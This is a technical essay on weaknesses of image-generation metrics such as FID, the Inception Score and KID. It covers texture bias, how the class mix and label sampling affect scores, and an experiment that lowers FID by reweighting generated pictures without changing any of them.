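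Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that the preference for texture exists. They point out that the borrowed texture in Geirhos and colleagues' pictures filled the background as well as the object and had contours of its own. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows further examples of supposed textures that contain outlines. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did in the original test.

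Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of the accuracy on intact pictures.

| Change to the picture | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Cut into 3×3 blocks and shuffled | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Cut into 6×6 blocks and shuffled | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |

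They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts. But the comparison is uneven, because by their own measurements smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape.

This dispute matters less for FID than it may seem, because fur and the outline of an ear are both local features. Naming an object doesn't require noticing that its parts are in the wrong places. ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83.2% of its accuracy on pictures cut into nine blocks with the blocks shuffled. People did even better, but someone who can name the dog in a scrambled picture would not call the picture good.

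The averaging step that produces the pre-logits loses more of the layout. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the shape category of the mixed pictures from the layers of ResNet-50, which ends with the same kind of averaging. The classifiers were 66.2% accurate just before that step, where chance is 6.25%, and less accurate after it. The loss is only partial, because each cell of the final grids already depends on a large part of the picture.

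### Which parts of a picture affect FID

To make their maps, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of a picture contribute most to a classifier's decision. FID describes a whole set of pictures, so they measured how it responds to one additional picture:

1. They computed the means and covariances of the pre-logits for 50,000 real pictures and 49,999 generated ones, and held these fixed.
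2. They passed one more generated picture through Inception-v3 and kept the 2,048 grids of 8×8 numbers that come just before the averaging.
3. They averaged each grid to get the picture's pre-logits $f$ and added these to the generated set. The new mean is $(49{,}999\,\mu_g + f)/50{,}000$, and the covariance changes in a similar way. They then computed the FID.
4. They calculated the gradient, which gives how much a tiny change in each cell of each grid would alter the FID. Squaring these values and averaging them over the 64 cells gives one weight per grid:

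$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FID}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|^2$$

5. They multiplied each grid $A^k$ by its weight $\alpha_k$, added up all 2,048 grids, and enlarged the resulting 8×8 map to the size of the picture as a heatmap.

Each pre-logit is a plain average of its grid, so the gradient is the same in all 64 cells. The weights therefore show only which features matter to FID, and the locations depend only on where those features are active. Squaring removes the sign, so a bright area may be raising the FID or lowering it.

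In portraits made by StyleGAN2, the bright areas of the maps were typically outside the face, where the classifier's most likely class would be, such as a bow tie, a seat belt or a mortarboard, although the maps were made without using the class predictions. Averaged over 50,000 portraits, the sensitivity was still highest outside the face.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an ImageNet class for faces. The classifier instead detects classes that fit the images poorly, which they call fringe classes. To reach a very low FID, a face generator has to match how often the classifier detects fringe classes such as seat belts and bow ties in the real photographs.

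For cats, which ImageNet does cover, the bright areas instead fell mostly on the animal, though background classes such as "washbasin" also appeared. This contrast is the most convincing part of the study because the type of generator and the method were the same for both subjects.

Ordinary Grad-CAM maps of the predicted classes highlighted similar areas, partly because both kinds of map are weighted sums of the same grids. As a more independent check, the researchers used the heatmaps to split the pixels into an important half and an unimportant half, then added noise to one half at a time. Noise in the important half raised the FID more. This confirms that the heatmaps mark roughly the right areas, though maps that start at 8×8 cannot show fine detail.

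*Fréchet Denoised Distance* (2024) presents similar maps for bicycle designs and reports that Inception-v3 tends to lose structural information. It attributes this loss to training on 1,000 classes, but takes that explanation from earlier papers. Its maps also reflect the size of the features, not their distance from the features of real pictures.

### Changing one thing in a face

Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023), in *F?D*, tested how sensitive Fréchet distances are to specific changes in a face. They generated 1,427 plain faces and made edited copies that each differed in one respect, such as a hat, glasses, skin tone or wrinkles. They computed the distances between sets of 1,000 faces with different shares of edited copies. With Inception-v3 features, hats had the largest effect, while skin texture, a chubby face and a frown had very little. In a second test, they blurred one region at a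 time in real portraits, and blurring the eyes hardly changed the distance.

This supports the claim that a classifier's features can miss things people care about. If a generator always drew blurry eyes, its FID would be barely worse.

But the labels are probably not the whole cause. SwAV, which was trained on ImageNet without labels, was also most sensitive to hats and insensitive to blurred eyes, and it was insensitive to blurred noses and mouths as well. Two of the three networks that Kabra and Balakrishnan chose because they were trained on faces were also insensitive to blur in these small regions. The third, trained to recognise individual people, was sensitive to it, and so was CLIP.

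The hat result needs some caution. Kabra and Balakrishnan added the hats with Stable Diffusion but made the glasses, wrinkles and skin tones with StyleGAN2, so the extractors may have reacted partly to traces left by Stable Diffusion. A hat also covers far more of the picture than a pair of eyes.

FID could be sensitive to hats and bow ties and still rank generators correctly. These accessories are part of the photographs that the generator is supposed to imitate, and a generator that draws faces badly will probably draw ties badly too, so FID would still favour the better generator. It misleads only when the score changes without a matching change in image quality, for instance when the class mix gets closer to the real one but the faces stay the same. Showing that this happens takes an experiment that changes only the class mix.

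### Scenes with several objects

ImageNet labels each photograph with one class, so the features may not handle scenes with several objects well. In *Investigating Object Compositionality in Generative Adversarial Networks*, van Steenkiste, Kurach and colleagues (2018) built generators out of identical parts that each draw one object, and trained them on pictures containing exactly three handwritten digits. A generator with four independent parts got the lowest (best) FID, even though it cannot reliably produce three digits. For example, if each part stays blank a quarter of the time, the pictures contain three digits on average, but only 42% of them contain exactly three.

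The researchers concluded that FID doesn't capture whether an image has the right number of objects, and they also asked people to judge the images. On two harder datasets with coloured digits, the raters favoured the generators built from parts over ordinary GANs by a large margin, even though the FIDs typically differed only slightly.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues suspect that Inception's training on single objects is the cause, but they did not test this. The FID formula could also be responsible, because it compares only means and covariances. A generator that gets the average number of digits right therefore matches much of what FID measures, whichever feature extractor is used. The FID differences between versions were also small, and handwritten digits are very different from anything in ImageNet.

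Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite this study as finding that FID focuses on only one of the objects in a picture, which is a stronger claim than the digit experiment supports. Lee and Kim's COCO result suggests that the features do register clutter, since the contrast between cluttered scenes and single subjects was the largest part of the FID. The two results are compatible because registering clutter is much easier than counting.

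*Object-Centric Image Generation from Layouts* (2020) also points to the mismatch between single-object training and complex scenes. It proposes SceneFID, which computes the distance on crops of individual objects. Cropping makes the pictures more like the ones Inception-v3 was trained on, but the score then doesn't measure how the objects fit together.

### What the critics recommend

Some critics want to replace Inception-v3. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, found that FID does not reflect how realistic diffusion models' pictures look to people, and they recommend DINOv2 features instead. Kabra and Balakrishnan favour CLIP and similar networks.

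Yang and colleagues propose FDr6, a score that uses six feature spaces rather than relying on a single extractor. In each space, it divides the generator's Fréchet distance by the distance of real validation photographs, and it then averages the six results. They present it as more robust than FID alone, but not as a replacement for human evaluation.

Replacing Inception-v3 is enough if its ImageNet training is the main problem, but if every network misses something, a replacement only changes what the score misses. Kabra and Balakrishnan's comparison of face generators gives some support to the second view, and they too advise using several feature spaces. StyleGAN2 had the lowest Fréchet distance in five of their six spaces, including Inception-v3 and CLIP. In the sixth, which came from the network trained to recognise individual people, a diffusion model did better, with a distance of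 6.9 compared with 17.8 for StyleGAN2.

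## How the mix of classes enters each score

Both main scores depend on a generator's class mix, and the size of the effect depends on how far apart the classes lie in the classifier's features.

### The Inception Score as a count of classes

Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, showed that the logarithm of the score is a difference between two entropies, where entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is:

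$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

Here $H(y) = -\sum_k p(y_k)\ln p(y_k)$ is the entropy of the class mix, which is largest when all classes are equally common. $H(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's average uncertainty about a single picture. If the classifier is certain about every picture, $H(y \mid x)$ is zero and the score is $e^{H(y)}$.

If the classifier is certain of every picture's class, a generator that makes four classes in equal shares gets an Inception Score of 4. If it drops one class and divides its pictures evenly among the other three, it scores 3. If it makes all four in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it scores about 3.6. The pictures could be equally good in all three cases.

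On ImageNet, researchers usually request every class about equally often, so $H(y)$ is close to its maximum of $\ln 1000$. The scores of good generators therefore differ almost entirely because of $H(y \mid x)$, and each score is roughly 1,000 divided by the effective number of classes over which the classifier spreads its probability for an image. For real validation photographs, which score 232, that number is about 4.3. Barratt and Sharma measured the classifier's uncertainty on such photographs directly and found 1.97 bits, equivalent to 3.9 classes.

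Many generators now score above 300. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists an IS of 158 for the generator REPA without guidance and 306 with it, and 350 for another generator, VAR. Guidance makes the classifier more certain about these pictures than about real photographs. A score above 232 therefore means that the pictures are easier to classify than real photographs, not that they are more realistic.

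The figure of 232 is specific to one set-up. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, report 331.8 for real ImageNet pictures of the same size, while Barratt and Sharma got only about 63 for the validation photographs. The mix of classes in each batch may explain the low score. Barratt and Sharma followed the original procedure of scoring ten batches of 5,000 pictures and averaging the results. If their software loaded the photographs class by class, each batch covered only 100 of the 1,000 classes, and shuffling the same photographs would have made the score several times higher.

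Barratt and Sharma's main objection is that real data don't get the best possible score. They imagine data from two overlapping bell curves, one centred at −1 and the other at +1. Points near 0 could belong to either class, so the real data score less than 2. A generator that put half its points far to the left and half far to the right would get the full 2. The equivalent on ImageNet is the generator that repeats one perfect picture per class. Barratt and Sharma came close to its score of 1,000 with a program that goes through the classes in turn and alters a picture until the classifier is certain it belongs to that class. The program reached 986 when it started from random noise and 900 when it started from a GAN's pictures, which looked no more natural afterwards.

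They also object to using the score on datasets other than ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the classifier's average uncertainty was 4.66 bits, equivalent to an even split among 25 classes. On random noise it was 6.51 bits, or 91 classes. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 photographs are closer to noise than to ImageNet. One reason is that CIFAR-10 has a single class for cats while ImageNet has several, so the classifier spreads its probability over those classes.

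As further evidence, Barratt and Sharma list the classes that the classifier predicted most often on CIFAR-10 and call several of them obscure. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because several of the listed classes correspond to CIFAR-10 classes. Barratt and Sharma take "sorrel" for the garden herb, but the ImageNet class is a reddish-brown horse, and horses are one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. "Moving van", "airliner", "container ship" and "Japanese spaniel" also have obvious counterparts, though "milk can" and "threshing machine" are less clear matches.

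There is another gap when a generator takes requests for particular classes, because IS ignores what the researcher asked for. Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, proved that the score is a product of two parts:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \mathrm{BCIS} \times \mathrm{WCIS}$$

The between-class part, BCIS, averages the classifier's predictions over all pictures made for the same request, then computes IS on those averages. The within-class part, WCIS, measures how much the predictions vary among those pictures. A generator that can make four classes perfectly gets an IS of 4 whether it always makes the requested class or ignores the request and picks one at random. In the first case BCIS is 4 and WCIS is 1, and in the second the two values are swapped.

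### The mean and covariance of a mixture

For FID, let $\pi_c$ be the share of pictures in class $c$, and let $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ be the mean and covariance of that class's features. The whole set then has

$$\mu = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mu_c, \qquad \Sigma = \underbrace{\sum_c \pi_c\,\Sigma_c}_{S_w} + \underbrace{\sum_c \pi_c\,(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top}_{S_b}$$

$S_w$ is the average variation within classes, and $S_b$ is the variation between the class means. If only the class shares change, the pictures in each class are as good or bad as before, so every $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ stays the same. But FID changes, because the formulas for $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ both include the shares.

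In an example with one feature and two classes, the class means are +2 and −2, and the variance within each class is 1. The real pictures are split 50/50, so their overall mean is 0 and their variance is 5.

| Generated pictures | Mean | Variance | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.4 | 4.84 | 0.16 |
| 70/30 | 0.8 | 4.36 | 0.66 |
| First class only | 2 | 1 | 5.53 |
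| 50/50, but every picture's feature is 0.5 too high | 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 |

The last row represents a flaw in every picture, and its distance is less than half that of a 70/30 mix of flawless pictures. The distance grows with the square of the error in the mix, so going from 60/40 to 70/30 doubles the error and roughly quadruples the distance.

This example exaggerates the effect of the class mix. Differences between the classes account for 80% of its variance, but *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (Kubaty, Tabor and Struski, 2026) measured a share of only 39% in Inception-v3's features for real ImageNet pictures. If the class means are changed to +0.8 and −0.8 to match that share, the 70/30 mix adds only 0.10 to the score, while the flaw in every picture still adds 0.25. It follows from the formulas that the mix affects the score, but not that it affects it more than visible flaws do. Which effect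 is larger also varies across directions in the 2,048-dimensional feature space, since the 39% is an average over all of them.

Kubaty and colleagues made the same measurement for pictures from LlamaGen, a generator they ran with guidance. The total variance was 13% lower than for real pictures, and the between-class share was 46%. These figures imply that the variation between classes was almost exactly right, but the variation within classes was about 23% too small. Pictures of the same class were too alike, which fits the effect of guidance on IS.

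The class mix could in principle change without affecting FID, if the shifts from the different classes cancelled out in both the mean and the covariance. This is very unlikely for ImageNet classes, because the overall mean stays the same only if those shifts add up to exactly zero, and 1,000 class means in a 2,048-dimensional space will almost never meet that condition. The effect on FID can still be too small to notice.

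### When a wrong mix is a real fault

If a generator trained on ImageNet makes dogs twice as often as they appear in the training photographs, FID should rise even if each dog looks perfect, because the generated set as a whole resembles the photographs less.

Portraits are different, because the classes found in them are mostly fringe classes. Some of these correspond to a real object, such as a bow tie, and a generator that produces too few bow ties does have a small fault. Others are only the classifier's best match for a blurred background or a patch of clothing. The formula treats all these cases alike, even though a mismatch in how often the classifier predicts "oboe" need not correspond to anything a person would notice.

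Nearly all the generators that researchers now compare on ImageNet let the user request a class. With these generators, the class mix depends mostly on how many pictures of each class the researcher requests. As long as the generator follows the requests, any error in the mix comes from how the test was set up.

### Missing classes

The simplest way to test how a score responds to the class mix is to leave classes out. Lucic and colleagues did this with real pictures from ten classes and found that FID was very sensitive to missing classes. FID stays the same when the real and generated sets trade places, so a generator that lacks one of ten classes gets the same FID as one that makes all ten when the real data contain only nine. Precision and recall can separate the two faults, since a missing class lowers recall and a superfluous one lowers precision. IS is worse than FID here because superfluous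 classes can raise it. If the real data contain five classes and a generator adds five unrelated ones, its IS doubles.

Ravuri and Vinyals tested for missing content differently. They replaced every photograph in the ImageNet training set with a generated picture of the same class, trained a classifier on the generated pictures, and tested it on real validation photographs. Its accuracy is the classification accuracy score (CAS). If the generated pictures cover what real ones look like, the classifier should do about as well as one trained on photographs.

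| Training pictures | Size | Top-1 accuracy | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 256×256 | 73.1% | 331.8 | 2.47 |
| BigGAN-deep | 256×256 | 42.7% | 109.4 | 11.78 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256×256 | 54.8% | 43.4 | 38.05 |
| Real | 128×128 | 68.8% | 165.4 | 1.61 |
| BigGAN-deep | 128×128 | 40.6% | 71.3 | 4.22 |
| HAM | 128×128 | 54.1% | 17.0 | 46.05 |

BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN at the time, scores much better on both IS and FID than its two rivals, which are not GANs, but classifiers trained on its images are much less accurate than those trained on theirs. At 128×128 pixels, its FID of 4.22 seems close to the 1.61 of real pictures, yet a classifier trained on its images is 28 percentage points less accurate than one trained on real pictures. When Ravuri and Vinyals broke the results down by class, they found classes that BigGAN-deep had failed to capture, which nobody had reported before.

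Each generated picture replaced a real one of the same class, so the class mix can't explain these failures. The generated pictures lacked variety or accuracy within their classes. FID can still stay low because it compares only statistics pooled over all 1,000 classes, so errors in one class can cancel errors in another.

Benny and colleagues illustrate the cancelling with two classes whose features form rings around the same centre. In one set the rings have radii of 1 and 3, and in the other 1.5 and 2.5. The Fréchet distance between the sets is about 0.03. They report zero because they averaged standard deviations where the formula requires variances. Other radii do give a distance of zero. For example, a set with radii of 1 and 7 has the same mean and covariance as one in which both radii are 5, although both classes are badly wrong.

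One proposed remedy is to compute the distance separately for each class and average the results, then add a second distance between the class means of the real images and those of the generated images. On ImageNet, however, no class has more than 1,300 training photographs, which is too few to estimate a 2,048×2,048 covariance matrix reliably.

CAS also has weaknesses. Ravuri and Vinyals acknowledge that a generator that had memorised the training photographs would get the same accuracy as the photographs themselves. A generator that mixed perfect pictures with obvious noise could do so too. The reversal in the table doesn't show that FID ranked the pictures' appearance incorrectly. Ravuri and Vinyals call the samples from all these generators visually appealing, but CAS measures how useful the samples are for training, which depends heavily on variety.

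### Random labels and even labels

To generate the 50,000 pictures, some researchers draw a class at random for each picture, while others request exactly 50 pictures of each class. With random draws, a class gets 50 pictures on average, but the count is typically off by 7, or 14%, and for a few classes it will be near 30 or 70.

*AlphaFlow* (Zhang, Siarohin and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching to an even mix of class labels lowers FID by up to 10% without changing the generator. The FID of its best model, which makes an image in two steps, fell from 2.15 to 1.95. Zheng and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing labels for five generators.

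| Generator | Random labels | Even labels | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT, no guidance | 8.61 | 8.54 | 0.07 |
| REPA, no guidance | 5.90 | 5.78 | 0.12 |
| REPA-E, no guidance | 1.83 | 1.70 | 0.13 |
| Zheng and colleagues' own, no guidance | 1.60 | 1.51 | 0.09 |
| SiT | 2.06 | 1.95 | 0.11 |
| REPA | 1.42 | 1.29 | 0.13 |
| DDT | 1.40 | 1.26 | 0.14 |
| REPA-E | 1.26 | 1.15 | 0.11 |
| Zheng and colleagues' own | 1.28 | 1.13 | 0.15 |

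FID drops by about the same amount in every row, 0.12 on average, whether it is above 8 or close to 1. As a percentage, the drop ranges from under 1% to almost 12%, so the effect became noticeable only when FIDs got very low. Some rows may reflect other differences too, because Zheng and colleagues took some of the random-label results from the original papers. For SiT with guidance, IS also fell from 270 to 260, which an even mix of labels should not cause. The two rows for Zheng and colleagues' own generator give the clearest comparison, because IS hardly changed.

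ImageNet's training set is not perfectly even either. Zheng and colleagues point out that 895 classes have exactly 1,300 photographs each, while the smallest has about 732. Since the set has about 1.28 million photographs, those 895 classes are within 2% of an equal share. Labels spread evenly across the classes are therefore much closer to the real mix than labels drawn at random.

#### Where the 0.11 comes from

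Kubaty and colleagues showed that FID computed on $N$ generated pictures exceeds its value for an unlimited number by roughly $a/N$, where $a$ depends on how the researcher chose the labels.

With random labels, the expected squared distance between the sample mean and the true mean is $(\mathrm{Tr}\,S_w + \mathrm{Tr}\,S_b)/N$, because both the pictures within each class and the class counts vary by chance. With even labels, the counts are fixed, so the $S_b$ term disappears.

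The covariance works the same way. Each of its entries is an average of products $h_k h_l$ of two features, which Kubaty and colleagues first centre and rescale using the real covariance. The variance of such a product is the sum of two parts, $W_{kl} + B_{kl}$. $W_{kl}$ is how much the product varies within a class, averaged over the classes, and $B_{kl}$ is how much its class averages differ from one another. Even labels remove $B_{kl}$. Adding up the savings gives

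$$a_{\text{random}} - a_{\text{even}} = \mathrm{Tr}\,S_b - \zeta + \sum_{k,l}\frac{B_{kl}}{2\,q_k q_l\,(q_k+q_l)}$$

The $q_k$ measure how much the real and generated features vary along each direction, and $\zeta$ is a correction that vanishes when the two covariances agree. For LlamaGen, $a$ was 34,131 with random labels and 28,652 with evenly distributed ones. Dividing the difference of 5,479 by 50,000 pictures gives 0.11. Kubaty and colleagues checked the formula on subsets of 10,000 pictures, where it predicted a gap of 0.438 between the two methods, and they observed 0.458.

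The 0.11 is also close to the average drop of 0.12 in Zheng and colleagues' table, which comes from entirely different generators. Zhang, Siarohin and colleagues report drops of 0.18 to 0.20 for two-step generation. These are larger than the formula predicts for LlamaGen, so the formula may not fully explain them.

About 99% of the effect comes from the covariance, whereas in the two-class example nearly all of it came from the mean. This is because a feature may respond to only a few classes. If a feature responds only to oboes, its variance over the whole set is nearly proportional to the number of oboes. With 57 oboes instead of 50, that variance is 14% too high. Each error is tiny, but they add up over the many entries of the covariance.

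#### Sampling noise or sensitivity to classes?

The effect is sampling noise, which shrinks toward zero as the number of pictures grows, but its size depends on how strongly the features separate the classes. If all classes had the same mean and covariance, it would not matter which ones the researcher drew, and the two methods would give the same FID. The effect also depends on the number of classes, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Kubaty and colleagues put it at only about 0.03.

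The label effect confirms that FID depends on the class mix, but it doesn't show that ImageNet training causes this. Any feature extractor that can distinguish cats from trucks should show some effect of this kind.

Zhang, Siarohin and colleagues report that FD-DINOv2 and FD-CLIP barely change when labels are spread evenly across classes, and they take this as a reason to prefer these metrics to FID. For FD-DINOv2, the change looks small mainly because the scores are so large. In their tests, FD-DINOv2 fell by 1.2 to 3.0 points, more than ten times the drop in FID, but from starting values between 97 and 186.

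A fairer comparison is with the difference between generators that the score is meant to detect. Zhang, Siarohin and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one, MeanFlow. The table shows the improvement they report beside the change that MeanFlow gets from even labels alone.

| Score | Improvement over MeanFlow | Effect of even labels on MeanFlow | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, one step | 0.52 | 0.14 | 27% |
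| FD-DINOv2, one step | 21.2 | 3.0 | 14% |
| FID, two steps | 0.12 | 0.20 | 167% |
| FD-DINOv2, two steps | 3.0 | 2.6 | 87% |

Measured this way, FD-DINOv2 is about half as sensitive to the labels as FID. But with two steps, the labels' effect on FD-DINOv2 is still nearly as large as the improvement. These are single comparisons between two trained models, so the ratios are rough.

The choice of labels matters most when one paper copies scores from another. FACM, a competing generator, has a published FID of 2.07 with even labels. The best model of Zhang, Siarohin and colleagues scores worse than that with random labels (2.15) but better with even ones (1.95). *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses even labels and correctly compares its two-step FID of 2.11 with AlphaFlow's even-label result of 2.16. Using AlphaFlow's random-label result of 2.34 would have made the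 lead look more than four times as large.

Kubaty and colleagues' result also allows a rough estimate of how much a missing class raises the FID. With random labels, each class count is off by about 14%, and these errors across 1,000 classes together add 0.11 to the FID. The increase grows with the square of the error, so a missing class, which is off by 100%, adds about 50 times as much as an ordinary class. That is roughly 0.005, far less than the variation between training seeds. Losing 20 unrelated classes would raise the FID by about 0.11, as much as switching from random to even labels lowers it. Losing 20 breeds of dog would raise it more, because their features are similar and the errors would add up in the same direction.

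## Whether matching classes alone can lower the score

Researchers can even out the class mix of an ImageNet generator's images by choosing which classes to request. A StyleGAN2 trained on faces doesn't accept a class as input, so its class mix can differ from that of the real images however many images it generates. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured how far its FID would fall if the classes matched. They kept the trained generator fixed and changed only which of its images counted towards the score.

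They wanted to know how large FID's perceptual null space is, their name for changes to a set of images that move the score without any change people can see. A large fall in FID guarantees better-looking pictures only if this space is small, because otherwise a generator could improve its FID a great deal while its pictures looked the same.

### Matching the most likely class

The simplest experiment used only the top-1 class, the one Inception-v3 considers most likely for a picture:

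1. The researchers classified 50,000 real photographs and counted how many fell into each class.
2. They generated pictures with StyleGAN2 and classified those too.
3. They kept a generated picture if its class still had room and discarded it if the class was full.
4. Once every class held as many generated pictures as real ones, they computed the FID of the pictures they had kept.

Matching classes this way is wasteful when the generator rarely produces images of a class that the classifier often assigns to real photographs. If the classifier labeled 2% of real portraits "oboe" but only 0.1% of generated ones, filling the 1,000 oboe places would take about a million generated pictures. In practice, a perfect match took 800,000 to 1.5 million pictures, depending on the subject.

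The table shows the results for five StyleGAN2 generators, each trained on one subject. Inception-v3 was the only extractor used to choose the pictures. The last three columns give the change in Fréchet distance when other extractors scored the same pictures.

| Subject | FID, random pictures | FID, classes matched | Change in FID | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 4.70 | −11.3% | −8.5% | −0.7% | −0.7% |
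| Cats | 8.25 | 7.37 | −10.7% | −8.4% | −1.0% | −1.2% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 5.17 | −8.5% | −3.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% |
| Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | −9.3% | −10.5% | −3.2% | −1.1% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 9.39 | −8.4% | −3.8% | −0.4% | −2.1% |

FID fell by 8–11% on every subject. Dufour and colleagues treat FID differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive, and every drop was at least six times that threshold.

Some of the fall occurs because matching the class counts also removes chance differences between them. Kubaty and colleagues put that effect at 0.11 points for 50,000 generated ImageNet pictures. Matching also cancels chance errors in the real sample, so the total effect might be about 0.2 points, less than half of the smallest fall, which was 0.48 points for cars. The comparison is rough, since portraits and cars are not ImageNet pictures, but it suggests that most of the fall came from a lasting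 difference in class mix. Dogs may be an exception, because that collection has only 4,678 real photographs and chance errors are larger in small samples.

The distance fell by 3–11% when measured with ResNet-50, which has a different design from Inception-v3 but learned from the same photographs and labels. It fell much less with SwAV, whose standard network is also a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs, but without the labels. On faces, the fall was about twelve times as large with the ResNet-50 trained on labels as with SwAV. SwAV's training differs in other ways too, but the labels are the most likely reason for the difference.

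The distance computed with CLIP fell by at most about 2%, with the largest drop for dogs. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, so matching the classes for dogs probably meant matching the breeds, which are a real property of a collection of dog pictures. It is harder to defend as an improvement when the match is in how often the classifier labels portraits "oboe".

### Choosing pictures to minimise FID

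A fall of 10% may be too small for anyone to judge from the pictures, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues acknowledge, so they looked for a way to produce a much larger one. They generated 250,000 candidates and gave each a weight $w_i$. With $f_i$ as the pre-logits of picture $i$, the weighted mean and covariance are

$$\mu_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \Sigma_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i-\mu_g(w))(f_i-\mu_g(w))^\top}{\sum_i w_i}$$

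All weights started equal. In each round, a program computed the FID from these two quantities, worked out how a small change in each weight would alter it, and adjusted all the weights slightly to lower it. After about 100,000 rounds, which took two days on one graphics processor, the researchers drew 50,000 pictures at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The same picture could be drawn more than once.

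Suppose a single feature is 1 for portraits with a bow tie and 0 for the rest, and it averages 0.6 on the real photographs and 0.5 on the generated ones. Giving every generated bow-tie portrait a weight of 3 and every other generated portrait a weight of 2 raises the generated average to 0.6, and the variance then matches too. This reduces the Fréchet distance to zero without changing any picture.

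With 2,048 features the weights can't satisfy every requirement at once, since there are 250,000 of them and about 2.1 million entries to match. They still did remarkably well:

| Subject | FID, random pictures | FID, chosen pictures | Change in FID | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% | −37.0% | −12.7% | −4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63.0% | −41.8% | −9.4% | −10.7% |
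| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −62.7% | −33.1% | −10.0% | −5.4% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72.3% | −38.5% | −16.7% | −11.1% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42.2% | −17.1% | −5.8% | −4.9% |

The smaller fall for dogs may be due to the smaller pool, because the researchers had only 25,000 candidates to choose from there.

The selection could also have fitted chance features of the particular real photographs used as the target. For faces, this can't explain much of the drop. The selection lowered the FID of 5.30 by 3.52, while sampling error makes up about 0.75 points of the original score, judging by how much the face generator's FID falls when the number of real and generated images rises from 10,000 to 50,000 each.

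In the ResNet-50 column, the percentage fall is 41% to 66% as large as with Inception-v3. ResNet-50 was not used to choose the pictures, so the selection did more than exploit quirks of one network. The rest of the fall may be specific to Inception-v3.

It is less clear whether this counts as matching classes, since the weights matched all the pre-logits. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore repeated the optimisation on the logits, which don't depend on at least half of the directions in the pre-logits. Ordinary FID then fell from 5.30 to 2.22 on faces, and across the five subjects the fall was 84–92% as large as the original one.

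So the class scores are enough to produce most of the effect. But a full set of logits contains much more information than the top class. Two portraits that Inception both classifies as "bow tie" can differ in hundreds of lower scores, which may depend on the lighting, the background or the pose. The two-thirds fall shows how much FID can change when Inception's whole output matches, which requires more than matching the mix of classes.

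### Matching lists of likely classes

In a further experiment, the researchers discarded the classifier's scores and kept only the most likely classes. For each picture, they made a list with one entry per class, setting the entries for the $N$ most likely classes to 1 and the rest to 0. With $N = 3$, a portrait might have a 1 for "seat belt", "bow tie" and "oboe". The average of these lists gives how often each class is in the top three, and their covariance reflects how often two classes appear there together.

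The researchers optimised the weights to match these two quantities, then computed ordinary FID on the images they sampled with those weights. The optimisation never used the pre-logits, so it didn't directly target FID.

With $N = 1$, the result was about the same as in the histogram experiment. FID on faces fell steeply as $N$ grew. It was already far lower at $N = 10$, and it levelled off slightly above the 1.78 that matching the pre-logits achieved. FD-CLIP barely changed, and the other four subjects showed the same pattern.

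To test whether any long list of facts about the classifier's output would affect FID as much, the researchers repeated the experiment with $N$ classes from the middle of each picture's ranking instead of the top. These lists had just as many 1s but significantly less influence on FID, so the classes near the top of the ranking matter most.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude that FID depends to a significant degree on which top classes occur together. I think "class" means less as $N$ grows. The classifier's tenth choice for a portrait may have a tiny probability and resemble nothing in the picture. Together, the top ten classes are more like a rough description of the image than a class label. Only the top-1 result, an 8–11% fall in FID, is about the class mix in the ordinary sense.

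### The same result with KID

FID compares only means and covariances, so the Gaussian fit might seem to be the weakness. A more thorough formula might detect differences that remain after the selection.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this by computing KID on the images they had chosen to give a low FID. The standard KID compares the first three moments of the features, which are averages of products of up to three features. They also used a version with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can in principle detect any difference between two distributions.

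| Subject | Change in FID | Change in KID | Change in RBF-KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | −66.4% | −87.5% | −88.1% |
| Cats | −63.0% | −87.7% | −87.9% |
| Cars | −62.7% | −87.1% | −86.6% |
| Places | −72.3% | −95.8% | −95.4% |
| Dogs | −42.2% | −94.1% | −94.2% |

KID fell by an even larger percentage than FID, although the optimisation had not targeted it. One reason is that the usual KID estimate has no upward bias from sampling, so it can fall almost to zero, while some of the remaining FID is sampling error that selection can't remove.

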